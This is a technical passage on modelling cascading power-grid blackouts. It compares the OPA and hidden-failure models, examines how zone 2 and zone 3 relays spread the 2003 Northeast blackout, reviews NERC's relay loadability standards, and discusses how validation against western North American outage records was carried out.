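The two models also differ when no line is overloaded. Suppose the strong lines have limits of 400 MW and the third has a limit of 250 MW. After the first outage, the remaining lines carry 333 MW and 167 MW, both within their limits. In OPA, the cascade always stops there. In the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model with p at 0.01, there is about a 2% chance that one of them trips wrongly, which overloads the last line and blacks out all the customers. The Idaho disturbance of 1994 began in much this way. OPA cannot produce a wrongful trip, because in OPA an outage affects nearby lines only by changing their flows.

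### Hidden failures in the early OPA papers

The papers that introduced and developed OPA between 2001 and 2004 contain no separate term for hidden failures. In their 2001 report, Carreras and colleagues list OPA and the hidden-failure model as different programs from different teams. They describe OPA as a tool for studying how a grid evolves through a series of blackouts, and Cornell's hidden-failure model as a tool for studying relay misoperation. An OPA paper in the same report says the fast loop "does not attempt to capture the intricate details of particular blackouts", and lists protection systems, dynamics and human factors among the details it omits.

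Dobson and colleagues repeated this warning in 2004, and their review of other research credited Chen and Thorp with representing hidden failures in detail. The strongest evidence comes from Dobson and Carreras, who compared five cascade models and then listed their planned improvements to OPA. The first is "Representation of hidden failures in OPA", and the others are generator trips and support for a standard file format.

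The confusion is understandable because the same research project supported both models, Dobson worked on both, and both use DC load flow and show signs of a critical loading. Each also has a small probability that a line goes out, but p applies to a line within its limit that is next to an outage, while p1 applies to a line at its limit anywhere in the grid.

### The slow loop

Between one simulated day and the next, the program makes small changes to the grid. The 2004 version has three rules:

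- Demand rises by 0.005% a day, or about 1.8% a year, with random daily variation on top.
- After a blackout, the program multiplies the limit of every line that was overloaded in it by a factor μ, which is slightly greater than 1.
- When spare generating capacity falls below a set margin, the program adds capacity at randomly chosen power stations whose lines can carry the extra output.

Under these rules, a weak grid has many blackouts, which lead to many upgrades. As the grid gets stronger, blackouts and upgrades become rarer, and demand catches up. Dobson and colleagues found that the simulated grid settles close to its critical loading, where the distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail. If demand grows by 2% a year and each upgrade raises a line's limit by 7%, an average line needs an upgrade about every three and a half years to keep pace.

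The factor μ is as much of a simplification as p1. It stands for repairs, maintenance, new equipment, changes in operating policy, and new or adjusted alarms and controls. If engineers correct a bad relay setting after a blackout, OPA can represent this only as a higher limit on the line.

The slow loop can also reverse the effect of an improvement. In one experiment on the 118-bus network, Dobson and colleagues prevented overloaded lines from going out when only a few were overloaded. This made small blackouts rarer, but once the grid had adjusted, large ones were more common, probably because a grid with fewer small blackouts gets fewer upgrades and drifts closer to its limits. Dobson and Carreras also report that more reliable components make small blackouts less likely but can, depending on how they are introduced, make large ones more likely.

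Chen, Thorp and Dobson, by contrast, found that better relays make large blackouts less likely. They held the grid fixed, so the two results are compatible. A utility that installed better relays might at first see the improvement they calculated, then lose some of it over the years as demand grew and there were fewer blackouts to prompt upgrades. Whether this happens depends on how close real grids are to the long-run balance in OPA, which Dobson and colleagues call an open question.

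Spare generation affects the kind of blackout. When it is small compared with daily swings in demand, OPA produces frequent blackouts with few line outages, because there is not enough power. When it is ample, blackouts are rarer but more likely to involve long cascades. On an artificial network with 94 nodes, the share of blackouts with more than 15 line outages rose from about 0.1% to 0.7% as spare generation increased. If a blackout occurred every 13 days, as in the North American record, the interval between large cascades would fall from 35 years to 5.

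### What values do p0 and p1 take?

In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues fitted OPA to blackout and outage records from western North America, using three models of the same grid with different amounts of detail. The smallest has 1,553 buses and 2,114 lines, and its main settings are as follows.

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
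|---|---|---|
| p0 | 0.106 / 2,114, or about 0.00005 | Daily probability that a given line goes out at random |
| p1 | 63 / 2,114, or about 0.03 | Probability that an overloaded line goes out each time the program tests it |
| γ | 1.07 | Width of the daily variation in demand |
| ΔP/P | 0.2 | Margin of spare generation below which the grid needs new generators |
| μ | 1.07 | Factor by which an upgrade raises a line's limit |
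| T | 365 days | Time needed to build new generators |

At this value of p0, a given line goes out at random about once in 55 years, and the grid as a whole has such an outage about every nine days. Utilities' outage records limit p0 to a certain range.

These random outages cannot represent hidden failures, because they are independent of one another. In OPA, if two neighbouring lines, A and B, are well below their limits, the probability that both go out on the same day is 0.00005 × 0.00005. If A's outage had a 0.01 probability of exposing a hidden failure on B, the probability that A goes out and B trips as a result would be 0.00005 × 0.01, which is 200 times higher.

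No comparable record exists for p1. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues call it "a poorly determined physical parameter" because its real counterpart combines several factors and is hard to measure directly. They therefore adjusted it, within a range they considered physically reasonable, until the simulated blackouts matched the data. A good match supports the settings as a whole, but it does not show how much of p1 comes from relays, trees or operators.

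The way OPA uses p1 also differs from the way a hidden failure works. The program tests an overloaded line again in every round of the fast loop. With p1 at 0.1, a line that stays overloaded through five rounds goes out with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

At the fitted value of 0.03, the result is 14%. The risk from a permanent defect does not build up this way, so Chen, Thorp and Dobson allowed a wrong trip only on a line's first exposure. OPA's repeated tests better suit a continuing danger, such as a hot line that may sag into a tree at any time until someone reduces the flow.

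The fitted value of p1 also depends on how much detail the modeller includes. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues keep the product of p1 and the number of lines constant at 63, so on their most detailed model, which has 22,113 lines, p1 is about 0.003, a tenth of its value on the smallest. This may be reasonable where the detailed model splits one long line into several sections, each of which can fail. But nobody can then compare p1 with the failure rate of an actual relay, which does not change when a modeller adds detail.

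Even this scaling failed at first on the most detailed model, because 56% of its lines are in tree-like parts of the grid, where customers depend on a single route. Dividing p1 by 10 for those lines restored the match with the data. The justification comes from the slow loop, where blackouts lead to upgrades. An outage on a tree-like line always cuts off customers and so counts as a blackout, while power in a meshed part of the grid can usually take another route. Overloaded lines in the trees must therefore go out less often to keep upgrades balanced across the grid. This argument does not depend on any difference between the relays on the two kinds of line.

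Researchers have also interpreted these outages in different ways. Dobson and colleagues prevented some overloaded lines from going out and took this to represent more effective action by operators. In *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures*, Qi, Sun and Mei (2014) studied simulated outages from a version of OPA that solves the alternating-current equations. They suggested that blocking particular relays in a real grid could prevent the most harmful sequences. Both interpretations fit OPA because it does not specify why a line goes out.

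OPA can produce a heavy tail even without line outages. In the early tests that Carreras and colleagues describe, when p1 was set to 0, no overloaded line went out, and blackouts consisted only of load that the grid could not serve within its limits. Near the line-limited critical point, the distribution of lost load still had a clear power-law tail. One of the papers in their report found a clear tail there only when p1 was 0, although another found some indication of one with p1 at 1. A heavy tail in OPA is therefore not evidence about relays, as was also true of the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model.

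### Versions with explicit protection failures

Later researchers added relays to the basic OPA model. Mei and colleagues developed an "improved OPA" whose fast loop includes relay protection, dispatching and automation, and whose slow loop covers changes in the grid, its operation and its planning. They intended it for large practical grids, for which they considered the original too inaccurate. Qi and colleagues list it among OPA's descendants, separately from the Cornell hidden-failure model.

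An explicit relay term allows a line to go out even when it is below its limit. Chen, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation of Cascading Outages Using a Dynamic Interaction Graph-Based Optimal Power Flow*, used a version of OPA with such a term on the 118-bus network. If M is the flow on a line divided by its limit, a line below its limit trips wrongly with probability

0.001 × M¹⁰

An overloaded line trips with probability 0.999, and each line has a 1% chance of failing at the start. The table compares this with the models described earlier.

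| Flow on the line | Basic OPA (1,553 buses) | Chen-Thorp-Dobson model | Version used by Chen, Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of limit | 0 | 0.01 on first exposure, otherwise 0 | 0.000001 |
| 90% of limit | 0 | 0.01 on first exposure, otherwise 0 | 0.00035 |
| Overloaded | 0.03 | 1 | 0.999 |

The new term makes wrong trips much more common on a heavily loaded grid. In a network of 200 lines that all carry half their limit, the chance that at least one trips wrongly is about 0.02%. At 80% of the limit, it is about 2%. These trips can happen anywhere, so a cascade can jump to a distant line that is not overloaded. Neither basic OPA nor the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model allows this. However, the formula does not require a nearby outage, so it represents relays that become less reliable as flow increases and only loosely represents hidden failures.

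The choice of formula affects how well a remedy appears to work. Chen, Ju and colleagues propose keeping the flow on the most critical lines below a set fraction of the limit, partly because this makes unwanted trips less likely. Under their formula, reducing the flow on a line from just under its limit to 80% of that limit cuts the probability of a wrong trip by 89%. If the exponent were 2 instead of 10, the same reduction would cut the probability by only 36%. Only data about relays could settle which exponent is right.

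Meyur raises a more basic objection to all rules of this kind. Real line relays do not trip based on the power flow measured at one end of the line. In one of Meyur's simulations, a line's mho relays did not trip in the scenario with the highest flow on that line. A rule based on flow can therefore trip a line that real relays would leave in service, or miss a trip caused by low voltage.

Meyur also found that more hidden failures do not always lead to longer cascades. The simulations compared hidden-failure probabilities of 0.2% and 65% after an attack on the grid. At 65%, many lines tripped immediately and cut off large blocks of customers, and fewer outages followed. No real protection system is likely to be that unreliable, so the result has little bearing on ordinary grids. Still, a modeller cannot assume that leaving relays out always makes cascades look shorter than they are.

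Other extensions of OPA concern the events that start a cascade. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) adds a probability that bad weather causes the outages on a given day, and makes initial outages cluster in space. Like the exposure rule, this makes nearby lines more likely to go out together, but the common cause is a storm rather than a defective relay.

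A model can also omit the mechanism altogether. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) describes a method that starts with a random line outage and chooses the next ones from patterns in utility records, such as how many lines tend to go out in one event and how far apart successive outages are. This includes wrong relay trips about as often as they occurred in the past, without estimating p or p1. But a utility cannot use such a model to predict the effect of changing its relays, because the past outages reflect the old ones.

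## What did relays do in the 2003 Northeast blackout?

On 14 August 2003, relays turned a local overload in Ohio into a blackout that cut off 61,800 MW to customers in eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The relays that spread it were working as their owners had set them. The cascade took about seven minutes. For nearly five minutes, relays disconnected one line after another in Ohio and Michigan, mostly because of heavy load and low voltage. Then the northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid and split into islands, most of which lost power.

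### The afternoon in Ohio

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not know. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into untrimmed trees and tripped. NERC, the industry's reliability council, called these common-mode failures, because three lines would almost never trip by chance within half an hour on a calm day. The power they had carried moved onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which began to sag and trip as well. One of these, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it touched a tree at 16:05:55.

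### The Sammis–Star trip

Two seconds later, a zone 3 relay tripped the 345-kilovolt line between Sammis and Star. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, there was no short circuit and no major power swing. The current was above the line's emergency rating, the voltage was low, and the reactive power flow was almost ten times its level earlier in the day. Together, these brought the apparent impedance Z inside the relay's zone, as a distant short circuit would have.

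The investigators' figures show how far Z had fallen. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit of apparent power, which combines useful and reactive power. If V is the voltage between two conductors in kilovolts and S is the apparent power in MVA, then

Z = V² / S

At normal voltage and full rated load, Z is 345² / 1,310, or about 91 ohms. Before the trip, the current was about 120% of its rating and the voltage at Star was 90.8% of normal. If the relay measured the same voltage, then

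Z = 91 × 0.908 / 1.2 = 69 ohms

The line was carrying only 9% more apparent power than its rating, but Z was 24% lower because it depends on the square of the voltage. When voltage drops and customers still draw the same power, current must rise, so the numerator of V/I shrinks while the denominator grows.

Whether 69 ohms is inside the zone depends on the angle by which current lags behind voltage. A mho relay that reaches 100 ohms at 85 degrees reaches 100 × cos(85° − θ) ohms at a load angle θ. The reach and load angles in this table are illustrative, not the actual settings and measurements at Sammis.

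| State of the line | Z | Load angle | Relay's reach at that angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated current, normal voltage | 91 ohms | 20° | 42 ohms | Stays in service |
| 120% current, normal voltage | 76 ohms | 20° | 42 ohms | Stays in service |
| 120% current, 90.8% voltage | 69 ohms | 30° | 57 ohms | Stays in service |
| The same, with more reactive power | 69 ohms | 40° | 71 ohms | Trips |

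In the last row, the size of Z has not changed, but the extra reactive power has rotated it towards the part of the plane where short circuits fall and the relay reaches farther. An operator watching only the current would have had no warning of this step.

The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have raised the voltage at Star to 95.9% and lowered the line's current to 101% of its rating. On those figures, the impedance measured by the relay would have risen back to 86 ohms. The Task Force concluded that this could have averted the blackout. But FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load at low voltage, and its operators did not shed any by hand.

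### Thirteen more lines

The loss of the Sammis–Star line cut the last 345-kilovolt path from southeastern to northern Ohio. Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, another thirteen important lines at 345 and 138 kilovolts tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to act like zone 3. The table lists the main steps, starting with Sammis–Star.

| Time | Line | How it tripped | Effect |
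|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Zone 3 | Power for northern Ohio shifted to routes farther west and through Michigan |
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | Ground faults, with a zone 3 trip in between | Northern Ohio lost another path from the south |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Zone 3, with voltage at 80% | Flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW |
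| 16:10:36 | Argenta–Battle Creek and Argenta–Tompkins | Zone 2 set like zone 3 | Detroit lost its main paths from southwestern Michigan |
| 16:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West | Zone 3 | Northern Ohio lost its last 345-kilovolt link to the east |

For the first three minutes, the grid settled into a new steady state after each trip. The trips sped up in Michigan, where the two Argenta lines tripped a tenth of a second apart. Their zone 2 relays reached more than 200% beyond the line and had no delay to let other breakers act first. The Perry line was lost 2.4 seconds after the first Argenta trip. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit were then connected to the rest of the grid only through Ontario, so their power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from about 300 MW to a peak of 3,700 MW.

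The Task Force found that all of these zone 2 and zone 3 relays operated according to their settings. It called them the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the cascade's geographic spread. Different utilities owned the lines, but their relays had a similar weakness, a reach long enough for heavy load at low voltage to look like a fault. Each lost line worsened this condition on the others by pushing more current through them and lowering the voltage further, which made their relays more likely to trip.

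The evidence is more mixed than this finding suggests. The Task Force says the relays tripped after each line overloaded, but its own simulation showed that the lines across western and northern Michigan were still within their ratings when they went out. Low voltage, the power swing or the long reach of the relays must have helped trip them. The Galion line had real ground faults, so it would probably have gone out even without a zone 3 relay.

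These trips count as hidden failures only if the long reach was a wrong setting. The long reach provided backup if a breaker failed at the next station, and it did no harm under ordinary conditions. The Mill Creek–Antelope trip of 1996 raised the same difficulty. In both cases, a sufficiently detailed simulation could have predicted the trips.

### What if the relays had waited?

A zone 3 relay waits only one or two seconds before tripping, but an overloaded line can last much longer because its wire takes time to heat up, stretch and sag into something. The Task Force estimated that without the zone 2 and zone 3 trips, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes. It cited the Dale–West Canton line, which had lasted 20 minutes.

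The estimate is rough because wind, load, tension and the clearance under every span all affect how long a line lasts. The investigators considered the exact delay impossible to predict, even with sophisticated modelling, but thought the overload might have lasted from 15 minutes to an hour. They had good reason to think that the grid would have held together throughout. Voltages around Cleveland and Akron were low but had stabilised after each outage, and the wider system did not become dynamically unstable until at least 16:10:38. If a line had then sagged into a tree, its relays would have cleared a real fault, and the grid would probably have settled again.

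It is harder to say whether anyone would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect serious trouble at 15:42 but still had not shed load when Sammis–Star tripped 24 minutes later. The amount they needed to shed was growing quickly as lines failed. Automatic load shedding at low voltage would have been more dependable, but northeastern Ohio had no such scheme. The investigators' modelling indicated that one might have acted by the time East Lima–Fostoria Central tripped. Slower relays would have made a rescue possible, but it would still have required better-informed operators or automatic load shedding.

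The Task Force therefore concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. NERC similarly listed as causes only problems that existed before the Sammis–Star line tripped, such as untrimmed trees and failed alarms. It put the effects of zone 3 relays among other deficiencies that needed more investigation.

### The trips that contained the blackout

The surge around Lake Erie also caused relays to trip on power swings. In a power swing, groups of generators speed up and slow down against each other, and power flows back and forth between them. Current on the connecting lines rises and voltage drops, so Z can move into a relay's zone without a fault. If it enters zone 1, the relay trips at once.

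This is most likely on long lines. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line, so its reach in ohms grows with the line's length. The lines from Homer City to Watercure Road and to Stolle Road, two of those that tripped between Pennsylvania and New York, are 285 and 333 kilometres long. At the 0.37 ohms per kilometre used earlier for a 345-kilovolt line, their zone 1 relays would reach about 84 and 99 ohms. On a 3.2-kilometre tie, like those between New York and Ontario, zone 1 would reach only about 1 ohm. Zone 1 on a long line can therefore reach as many ohms as zone 3 on another line, but it trips without zone 3's delay.

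The two Homer City lines tripped at 16:10:39 and had no zone 3 relays. At 16:10:45, zone 1 relays at both ends of the Wawa–Marathon lines separated northwestern Ontario, which kept its power through connections to Manitoba and Minnesota. In the same second, the 500-kilovolt Branchburg–Ramapo line between New Jersey and New York disconnected. It had been carrying 4,500 amperes at 79% of normal voltage, an apparent impedance of about 51 ohms. The investigators could not tell whether the swing had then entered zone 1 or a signal from another station had tripped the line.

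The northeast was now separate from the rest of the eastern grid. South and west of the split, the grid had about 3,700 MW of surplus generation and a frequency of 60.3 hertz, but it suffered no serious disruption. The northeast had too little generation and broke apart further. Most of New England and the Maritime Provinces survived as one island, and an island in western New York kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand.

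These separations also disconnected lines that had no fault, but they stopped the cascade from spreading south and west. A measure that counts every trip without a fault as harmful would therefore misclassify these trips. The investigators also found no deliberate scheme that would have done better. They considered automatic schemes to cut one region off from its neighbours in advance, but found no event that could have triggered one in time, and warned that separation could itself cause damaging swings.

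### Generators that left too early

More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down during the blackout. Only 29 tripped before the Perry line went out at 16:10:38.6. Another 50 tripped as the northeast separated, and 431 tripped after that, when the surviving islands most needed their power.

In most of the northeast, automatic load shedding begins when frequency drops to 59.3 hertz and continues in steps as it falls further. The last step is just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which generators' own protection is supposed to disconnect them. An isolated part of the grid with 10,000 MW of demand and 8,000 MW of generation can recover by shedding 2,000 MW of demand. But if a 500 MW generator trips in the meantime, the area is still 500 MW short after the shedding and its frequency keeps falling, which may trip the next generator.

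The Task Force found that many generators' settings did not fit the region's load-shedding plan. Frequency keeps falling for several cycles after relays cut off customers, so a generator with too short a delay can trip just before the plan takes effect. Some units also disconnected at 90% of normal voltage or higher. The investigators saw no need for such a setting above 80%, since a plant's motors typically keep running until voltage drops to about 70%. These settings gave priority to the individual machine, and nobody had coordinated them with the island's needs.

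Another control acted outside the situation it was designed for. New Brunswick had an automatic scheme to disconnect generators if its 345-kilovolt link to New England failed. The power surge triggered the scheme while the link was still intact, and it disconnected 380 MW of generation.

Investigators will never be able to explain all the generator trips, because the owners of 40% of the units that went offline during or after the cascade gave no useful information about the cause. Anyone using the 2003 blackout to model how generator protection behaves is therefore missing a large share of the cases.

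### Earlier blackouts

A relay that tripped on load also started the Northeast blackout of 9 November 1965. A backup relay disconnected one of five 230-kilovolt lines carrying power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto, because the flow had exceeded the relay's setting of 375 MW. The power moved to the other four lines, which all tripped within 2.5 seconds. The blackout interrupted more than 20,000 MW of load and affected 30 million people.

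The operators in 1965 did not know about the relay's 375 MW setting, so its behavior was opaque to them even though its logic was simple. The industry founded NERC three years later because of the 1965 blackout, but in 2003 heavy load could still trip important lines before operators had time to respond.

The Task Force also reviewed other blackouts in which protection went wrong. In New York in 1977, a bent relay contact improperly tripped a line during a power surge, which is a hidden failure in the strict sense. On the West Coast in 1982, a backup scheme for splitting the grid did not operate because its settings did not account for the flows in so severe a disturbance. A single failure probability for all relays would treat these faults alike, even though maintenance might have found the bent contact and only a study of extreme conditions could have revealed the wrong settings.

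### The relay loadability rule

In February 2004, NERC directed transmission line owners to evaluate the zone 3 relay settings on all their lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The Task Force asked NERC to include important lines at 115 and 138 kilovolts, and to look for zone 2 relays set to operate like zone 3. By then, Consumers Power, which maintained the Argenta lines in Michigan, had shortened the reach of the relays on those lines from 88 to 55 ohms.

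The review led to a mandatory standard on relay loadability, the amount of load a line can carry without its relays tripping. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first version, PRC-023-1, in March 2010. According to NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024), relays must not trip an overloaded line before operators have a chance to relieve it, but must still detect every fault.

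The standard gives owners a dozen criteria and lets them choose one for each end of a line. The first is the formula given earlier, based on 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. An owner who has studied how much current the line can carry for 15 minutes may instead use 115% of that figure. A third option starts from the most power that the line could carry in theory, with ideal sources at both ends. If X is the line's reactance, this limits the relay's reach at a load angle of 30 degrees to

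0.85X / (√3 × 1.15 × 0.816) = 0.52X

A mho relay that reaches farthest at 85 degrees could then extend to only 0.91X, which is less than the whole line. An engineer using this criterion would need a differently shaped zone, or logic that blocks tripping under load, to protect the line's far end.

The first criterion could have kept the illustrative Sammis–Star relay from tripping, depending on the line's rating and the load angle. With FirstEnergy's rating of 1,310 MVA, the criterion allows a mho relay to reach about 90 ohms at 85 degrees. That relay would reach 64 ohms at the assumed load angle of 40 degrees, so it would not have tripped at a Z of 69 ohms. However, a neighbouring utility and the two regional grid coordinators were using an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA for the same line. With that rating, the criterion allows a reach of about 109 ohms, or 77 ohms at 40 degrees, and the relay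 would still have tripped. A lower rating is more cautious for an operator but permits a longer-reaching relay. The criterion also tests the relay only at a load angle of 30 degrees. At 50 degrees, even the relay set for the higher rating would reach 74 ohms and trip.

Two companion standards deal with other problems from 2003. PRC-025 covers the loadability of generator relays. NERC asked FERC to decide on it together with the third version of PRC-023, so that the two standards would be consistent. NERC's *PRC-026-1 Reliability Standard* addresses relays that trip lines during stable power swings, when the grid would have settled by itself if the lines had stayed in service.

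The latest approved version of the loadability rule, PRC-023-6, changes little about how far relays may reach. FERC (2024) approved it on 24 January that year. It removes a separate requirement about logic that blocks tripping during power swings, because the main requirement already obliges owners to keep that logic from blocking trips for real faults. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan Project 2021-05 Modifications to PRC-023* (2022), owners have at least 39 months to comply after a planner adds a line to the list of covered lines, so a noncompliant setting can legally stay in place for more than three years.

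Engineers are still working out how to apply the rule. Ndusorouwa (2026) reported in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* that NERC had posted a technical reference with example calculations in March 2025, but that a guide to the main requirement was still awaiting approval in July 2026. The same working group has begun a short paper on artificial intelligence in protection systems and has discussed research on a tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. Such a tool could reduce human error, but a mistake in its method could put the same bad setting on many relays.

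### Should utilities keep zone 3?

The rule limits zone 3 relays but does not ban them. By 2003, many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using them on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, because an extreme overload could make the relays trip the lines. Removing zone 3 prevents these trips, but it also removes a backup that does not depend on equipment at the next station. If the breaker there and its local backup both fail, there may be no relay left to clear the fault.

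Horowitz and Phadke (2006), in *Third zone revisited*, argued that utilities should decide case by case whether to keep a remote third zone. They set out which station designs and protection schemes need one, and where utilities can remove it without making protection less reliable. The answer depends largely on a station's existing local backup. Utilities such as Great River Energy and Xcel Energy still make different choices.

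Replacing or modifying relays costs money, and sometimes the station itself has to change. Horowitz and Phadke therefore introduced the idea of critical locations, where an unwanted zone 3 trip would seriously threaten the whole system, to help engineers judge whether the risk at a given station justifies the expense. Thorp and Wang had ranked New York's relays for a similar purpose. Engineers can also check zone 3 settings against extreme but plausible combinations of current, voltage and load angle to find out in advance which relays would trip.

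## Do the simulated blackouts match the statistical record?

Simulated blackouts can match the record of real ones closely, but only after researchers have adjusted the model. In two studies of western North America, OPA reproduced how often blackouts of each size occur and how many lines go out in them. It did worse on the later stages of long cascades in the 2013 study. In the 2019 study, it failed on the most detailed grid model until its developers changed p1 for more than half of the lines. Models without relays, and even one without electrical physics, produce the same kind of heavy tail, so a good match is weak evidence that a model treats relays correctly.

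### What the researchers compared

A random simulation will rarely reproduce a particular blackout step by step. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016), a review by a working group of the engineering society IEEE, considers an exact match too strict a requirement. Even a real grid can respond differently to similar faults on different days, because a tiny change may decide whether a line trips. Researchers therefore compare statistics gathered over many years. For OPA, they compared blackout sizes, the number of line outages in each cascade, and propagation (the number of child outages divided by the number of parent outages).

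Data on blackout sizes come from reports that American utilities have to file. Events that require a report include an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes, emergency load shedding of at least 100 MW, and an interruption of at least an hour for more than 50,000 customers.

The outage data come from one utility, the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest, which recorded 8,864 automatic line outages over ten years. Its records give the minute when each line went out but not which outage caused which. Morgan, Dobson and colleagues inferred this from the timing in *Extreme Events Phase 2* (2011), a report for the California Energy Commission. They put successive outages less than an hour apart in the same cascade, and those in quick succession in the same generation. This gave 5,227 cascades with an average of 1.7 outages each.

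The initial generations of all these cascades contained 6,254 outages and the next generations 1,143, so propagation at the first step was 1,143 / 6,254, or 0.18. It then increased:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

At these rates, 1,000 initial outages lead to about 183 in the next generation, then 69, 36 and 25. Most cascades stop after the initial outages, but the longer a cascade has lasted, the more likely it is to continue.

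Outages that occur close together do not necessarily cause one another. The utility had an outage about every ten hours, so if outages were independent, about 10% would fall within an hour of the previous one. In the record, 41% do. Coincidence therefore explains only a small part of the clustering, but a storm that brings down several lines within an hour also counts as a cascade.

### The 2013 test

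Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues (2013) published the first full comparison in *Validating OPA with WECC data*. WECC is the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees the reliability of the western grid. The team used a 1,553-bus model of that grid and set p1 between 0.05 and 0.10. The real grid had 0.0368 blackouts a day, or about one every 27 days, and the simulated grid had between 0.03 and 0.04 a day.

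In an earlier stage of the same work, Morgan and colleagues also found excellent agreement between simulated and recorded sizes for blackouts that cut off more than 1% of demand, and between the numbers of lines lost. But the simulation did not reproduce the way propagation rises in later generations of a cascade. They suggested that a larger grid model might correct this.

The mismatch matters because propagation describes how a small disturbance becomes a large one. OPA produced about the right number of large blackouts but got the later steps towards them wrong, so a model can match the final sizes of blackouts without representing the process correctly.

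### The 2019 test

In their 2019 study, Carreras and colleagues fitted the settings on the smallest of their three models of the western grid, where they could simulate 200,000 days, or almost 550 years. For the larger models they scaled p0 and p1 by the number of lines, a rule that had worked on artificial networks.

| Test | Buses | p1 | Agreement with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,553 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Good on size, poor on later propagation |
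| 2019 | 1,553 | 0.030 | Good on size and number of outages, satisfactory on propagation |
| 2019 | 2,504 | 0.019 | Much the same, without refitting |
| 2019 | 19,402 | 0.0028 | Failed "fairly badly" |
| 2019 | 19,402 | 0.0028, but 0.00028 on tree-like lines | Good |

The result at 2,504 buses is the most persuasive success, because the scaling rule fixed p0 and p1 in advance. The same rule failed at 19,402 buses. To find out why, Carreras and colleagues simplified the detailed network in three ways. They replaced every tree-like branch with a single bus, then did the same to every section connected to the main grid through only one bus, and finally merged chains of buses as well. The original rule worked on all three simplified networks, which had between 4,866 and 8,590 buses. The tree-like branches, not the network's size, therefore caused the failure.

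Changing p0 in those branches made little difference, so Carreras and colleagues divided p1 by ten there, which halved its average across the grid. Their argument about balanced upgrades supports lowering p1, but they confirmed the factor of ten against the same blackout data. The final match therefore shows that OPA can fit the detailed network, but it does not independently test the correction.

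On the 1,553-bus network, the 2013 values of p1 were between 1.7 and 3.4 times the 2019 value. The grid was the same, but the researchers had changed other settings, including the daily variation in demand. In OPA, every variation within a fixed range had previously been equally likely, which made blackouts increase abruptly once the range approached the margin of spare generation. The new version used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7%, based on 304 days of data from New England. If p1 measured a physical property of lines and relays, a better description of demand would not change it. But p1 is fitted, so its value can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

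Even in 2019, the data did not determine a single value. Carreras and colleagues found "multiple solutions" that matched the record reasonably well and reported one typical case. A few of the solutions were close together when every setting was kept within a realistic range. Propagation also improved on the 1,553-bus network itself, so a larger grid cannot fully explain the improvement.

Two features of the comparison make the agreement harder to judge. Carreras and colleagues call it good or very good based on plots and report no formal test of fit, although standard tests exist. They also set the threshold for a simulated blackout as a share of demand, because demand grows over the simulated decades. The threshold is 0.01% if line outages cascade and 0.04% if they do not. On a grid serving 100,000 MW, these are 10 and 40 MW, well below the limits at which utilities must report lost power.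 The simulated frequency of blackouts depends partly on these thresholds.

### The same tail without relays

Bialek and colleagues write that a good statistical match is a positive sign but does not prove that a simulation is valid. A large mismatch is more conclusive. A model that produced no heavy tail, for example, could not be valid for long cascades. They also recommend comparing the quantities users will draw conclusions about. By that standard, a match on blackout size supports estimates of how often large blackouts occur, but not estimates of how much improving the relays would help.

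The abstract CASCADE model shows why. Suppose its n components start with random loads between 0 and 1 and fail above 1, a disturbance adds a load d to each, and every failure adds a load a to the others. As long as d + na is no more than 1, the probability that exactly r components fail is

P(r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × d × (d + ra)^(r−1) × (1 − d − ra)^(n−r)

For two components with d = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If failures added no load, it would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the extra load makes a double failure five times as likely.

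Because the loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding a load *a* to each of *n* components pushes about *na* of them over the limit. The product *na* is the model's propagation, λ. In an example by Dobson and colleagues with 1,000 components, λ is 0.5 when the average load is 60% of the failure load, 1 at 80% and 2 at 90%. The number of failures has a roughly exponential tail at 60% and follows an approximate power law at 80%. At 90%, there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail.

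An even simpler model, the branching process, gives almost the same result. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average, with no reference to loads or lines. For large cascades with λ near 1, the probability of r failures is roughly proportional to

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), where r₀ = 1 / (λ − 1 − ln λ)

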